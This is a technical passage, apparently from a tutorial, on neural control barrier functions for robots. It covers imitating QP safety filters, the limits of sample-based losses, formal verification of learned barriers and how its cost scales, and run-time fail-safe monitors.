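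GCBF+ replaces both the hand-written barrier and the QP, so this comparison can't separate their effects. It doesn't show how a QP with the learned barrier would have performed, or whether better barrier parameters would have closed the gap. In crowded spaces, robots using GCBF+ blocked one another and fewer reached their goals. A reinforcement-learning baseline kept nearly all its robots moving to their goals but had more collisions.

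Zhang and colleagues prove that a valid barrier of this kind guarantees safety for groups of any size, including groups much larger than those in training. The theorem assumes that the barrier condition holds in every state, which training doesn't guarantee.

### Imitating the QP

If the QP can be solved offline but runs too slowly on the robot, a network can learn to reproduce its output. *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions* (Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) trained such a network for a simulated boat that had to avoid five circular obstacles in wind and currents. The QP had to allow for the worst possible disturbance, and finding that disturbance required a further optimisation for each obstacle.

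Training only on the QP's own trajectories works badly. Small errors take the network into states outside those trajectories, where it has no examples and makes larger errors. Yaghoubi and colleagues therefore used a version of DAgger, an algorithm that collects examples from the states the learner reaches. A weighted average of the QP's action and the network's action steers the boat, and the weight shifts towards the network in each round. The QP supplies the correct action for every state visited, and the network trains again on all the examples so far.

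Training this way can require solving far fewer QPs than training through a safety layer. Each QP's solution here depends only on the state, so the algorithm solves it once and reuses the solution in every later pass. A safety layer has to solve a new QP whenever the network's output changes.

The network imitates the QP without its safety guarantee, and Yaghoubi and colleagues leave a safety proof to future work. Suppose the QP returns (1.5, 0.5) near wall 1 and the network outputs (1.55, 0.55). The error is 0.05 in each component, and the action exceeds the limit by 0.1. Like the unmodelled wind in the earlier example, a persistent error takes the robot past the line, here by 7 centimetres. An error of the same size in the opposite direction would be harmless, but a squared imitation loss penalises both equally. Tightening the limit by 0.1 in the training QPs would fix this example, provided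 the error in each component never exceeds 0.05 in any state.

Two recent methods keep part of the QP. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a spacecraft controller to imitate a computationally demanding planner, then corrects its output with a one-step QP in flight. The slack in that QP relaxes only the requirement to approach the target, so safety takes priority. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network in which each block performs one iteration of a QP method, with constraint coefficients learned from experience. About ten iterations are enough for satisfactory performance. Fixing the number of iterations makes the running time predictable, but the result only approximates the QP's solution.

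### Why a low average loss is not a proof

The average loss can be very low even when a state is dangerous. If one state in a million violates the barrier condition by 1 and the rest satisfy it, the average loss is 0.000001. Dawson and colleagues stress that even a loss of exactly zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the condition.

Samples also become sparse quickly as the state gains components. If the 100,000 states in the satellite example were spread evenly over a grid, a state with two components would have about 316 values for each. The satellite's state has six components, so each would have fewer than seven values, and with the ten components of the quadrotor in the introduction, each would have about three.

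Fresh random samples can give a statistical bound on how often the condition fails. If a fraction p of states violate it, the chance that N independent samples all pass is about e^(−Np), which falls to 5% at p = 3/N. If 100,000 new states all pass, then with 95% confidence at most 0.003% of states violate the condition. A robot that acts 20 times a second visits 72,000 states in an hour, so this bound still allows about two violations an hour. The bound holds only if the robot visits states in the same proportions as the samples. A policy that trains against the barrier may instead learn to go where the barrier is wrong, because a fast route through an obstacle earns more reward.

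If the barrier condition holds with a margin at the sampled states, it can be guaranteed at the states between them too. Suppose the quantity in the condition changes by at most 5 times the largest change in any state component. If it is at least 0.1 at a grid point, it stays non-negative as long as no component moves by more than 0.02. Grid points can then be 0.04 apart, so a component with a range of 4 needs 100 values. The full grid needs 10,000 points for two such components, 100 million for four and 10²⁰ for ten.

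### Verifying a neural barrier

The method of Vertovec and colleagues must show that the barrier function h is negative in every unsafe state and that, wherever h is non-negative, some permitted action satisfies the control barrier function (CBF) condition. Formal verification reduces the number of regions to check by using large regions where the condition holds by a wide margin and small ones where it nearly fails.

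The method first bounds the network's output over a region of states. It replaces each curved activation function with two straight lines, one above and one below, and carries these linear bounds through the layers. The CBF condition also contains the gradient of h, which is a product of the layers' Jacobians. To bound a product of two uncertain numbers a and b, note that (a − a_min)(b − b_min) cannot be negative, so

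ab ≥ a_min b + b_min a − a_min b_min

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The method similarly bounds the system's dynamics, using a linear approximation and a limit on its error.

This gives lower and upper bounds on the left-hand side of the condition L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) ≥ 0 for the best permitted action u. If the bounds for a region are 0.1 and 0.5, the condition holds throughout. If they are −0.6 and −0.2, it fails throughout, and any state in the region with h ≥ 0 is a counterexample. If they are −0.2 and 0.3, the region is undecided, so the method cuts it in half and bounds each half separately, since smaller regions give tighter bounds.

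The training code can also add counterexamples to the data, retrain the barrier and repeat the verification until none remain. This loop is not guaranteed to end, and every round adds the computing time of another verification.

Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test barriers completely on an older consumer GPU. They compared their method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear logical formulas. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two others, including a network with 512 hidden neurons that their method verified in 145 seconds. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues put the practical limit for verification at around 100 neurons.

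Passing this test shows that a safe action exists, but the policy may not choose it. The deployed system therefore still needs a QP or a formula to correct the policy's actions. Removing this correction requires verifying the actions the policy itself chooses.

*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) verifies learned barriers for two small systems. Verification took about 9 seconds for a pendulum with two state components and a barrier of 20 neurons, and 18 seconds for a bicycle with three components and a barrier of 10 neurons. A third network, fitted to 2,000 samples, replaces the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that fitted model and don't cover any difference between it and the real machine.

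Both this method and that of Ren and colleagues rely on the fact that ReLU networks are made up of flat pieces. A network with 20 neurons can have up to 2²⁰ pieces, about a million. But by Nagumo's argument, invariance depends only on what happens at the boundary, so Ren and colleagues find one piece that the line h = 0 crosses, then move from neighbour to neighbour until they have checked the whole boundary. Because the gradient is constant on each piece, their test is exact, so it can also prove that a barrier is invalid.

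### Training time saved and verification time added

Adding neurons slows verification, but adding state components slows it more. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets*, the time for the main step grew roughly as Nᵈ, where N is the number of neurons and d is the number of state components. With two components, going from 32 to 64 neurons made the step take about four times as long. By the same rule, doubling the neurons with ten components would make it take about 1,000 times as long.

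Vertovec and colleagues' results also suggest that verification time grows steeply with the number of state components. Of their two problems with control inputs, one has two state components and took 4,608 regions and 6 seconds. The other, apparently a cart balancing a pole with four state components, took 3 million regions and 36 minutes. Each extra component therefore multiplied the number of regions by about 26. If that factor held up to ten components, verification on the same GPU would take about 19,000 years. Two problems with different networks and dynamics are weak grounds for a forecast, but a faster GPU clearly would not be enough.

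But a hinge loss saves training time. In the section on training cost, solving the QPs for a million updates took between 85 minutes and almost six days, depending on the time per QP. For a system with two or three state components, verification takes seconds, so training with a hinge loss and then verifying the result can take less time overall. For a quadrotor, a complete proof may be infeasible, in which case training with a hinge loss saves time but gives up the guarantee.

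Small systems also have the least need for a learned barrier, because classical methods can compute their safe regions numerically. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that the computation these methods require grows exponentially with the number of state components. Neural barriers avoid that growth by giving up the formal guarantee, which verification restores.

Removing the correction also doesn't save much time in operation for a single robot, because one learned barrier gives one linear constraint, which the ReLU formula can enforce if the action limits don't interfere. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) also avoid a QP at run time without relying on a loss. They train the policy and the barrier parameters together and build the constraints into the network's output, but their method must start from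 a valid barrier.

Relying on a loss is easier to justify for large groups of robots, where the constraints couple the robots' actions and a central QP becomes too slow. Completely verifying a group's joint state is even less realistic, so the run-time monitor that Dawson and colleagues suggest is relevant here. It checks the barrier condition at every step and switches to a fail-safe mode if the condition fails. Near wall 1, the action (2, 1) gives ḣ₁ + h₁ = −1, which would trigger the switch. The check takes very little computation, but it is only as reliable as the learned barrier, and the fail-safe mode must be able to keep the robot safe from the state in which it takes over.
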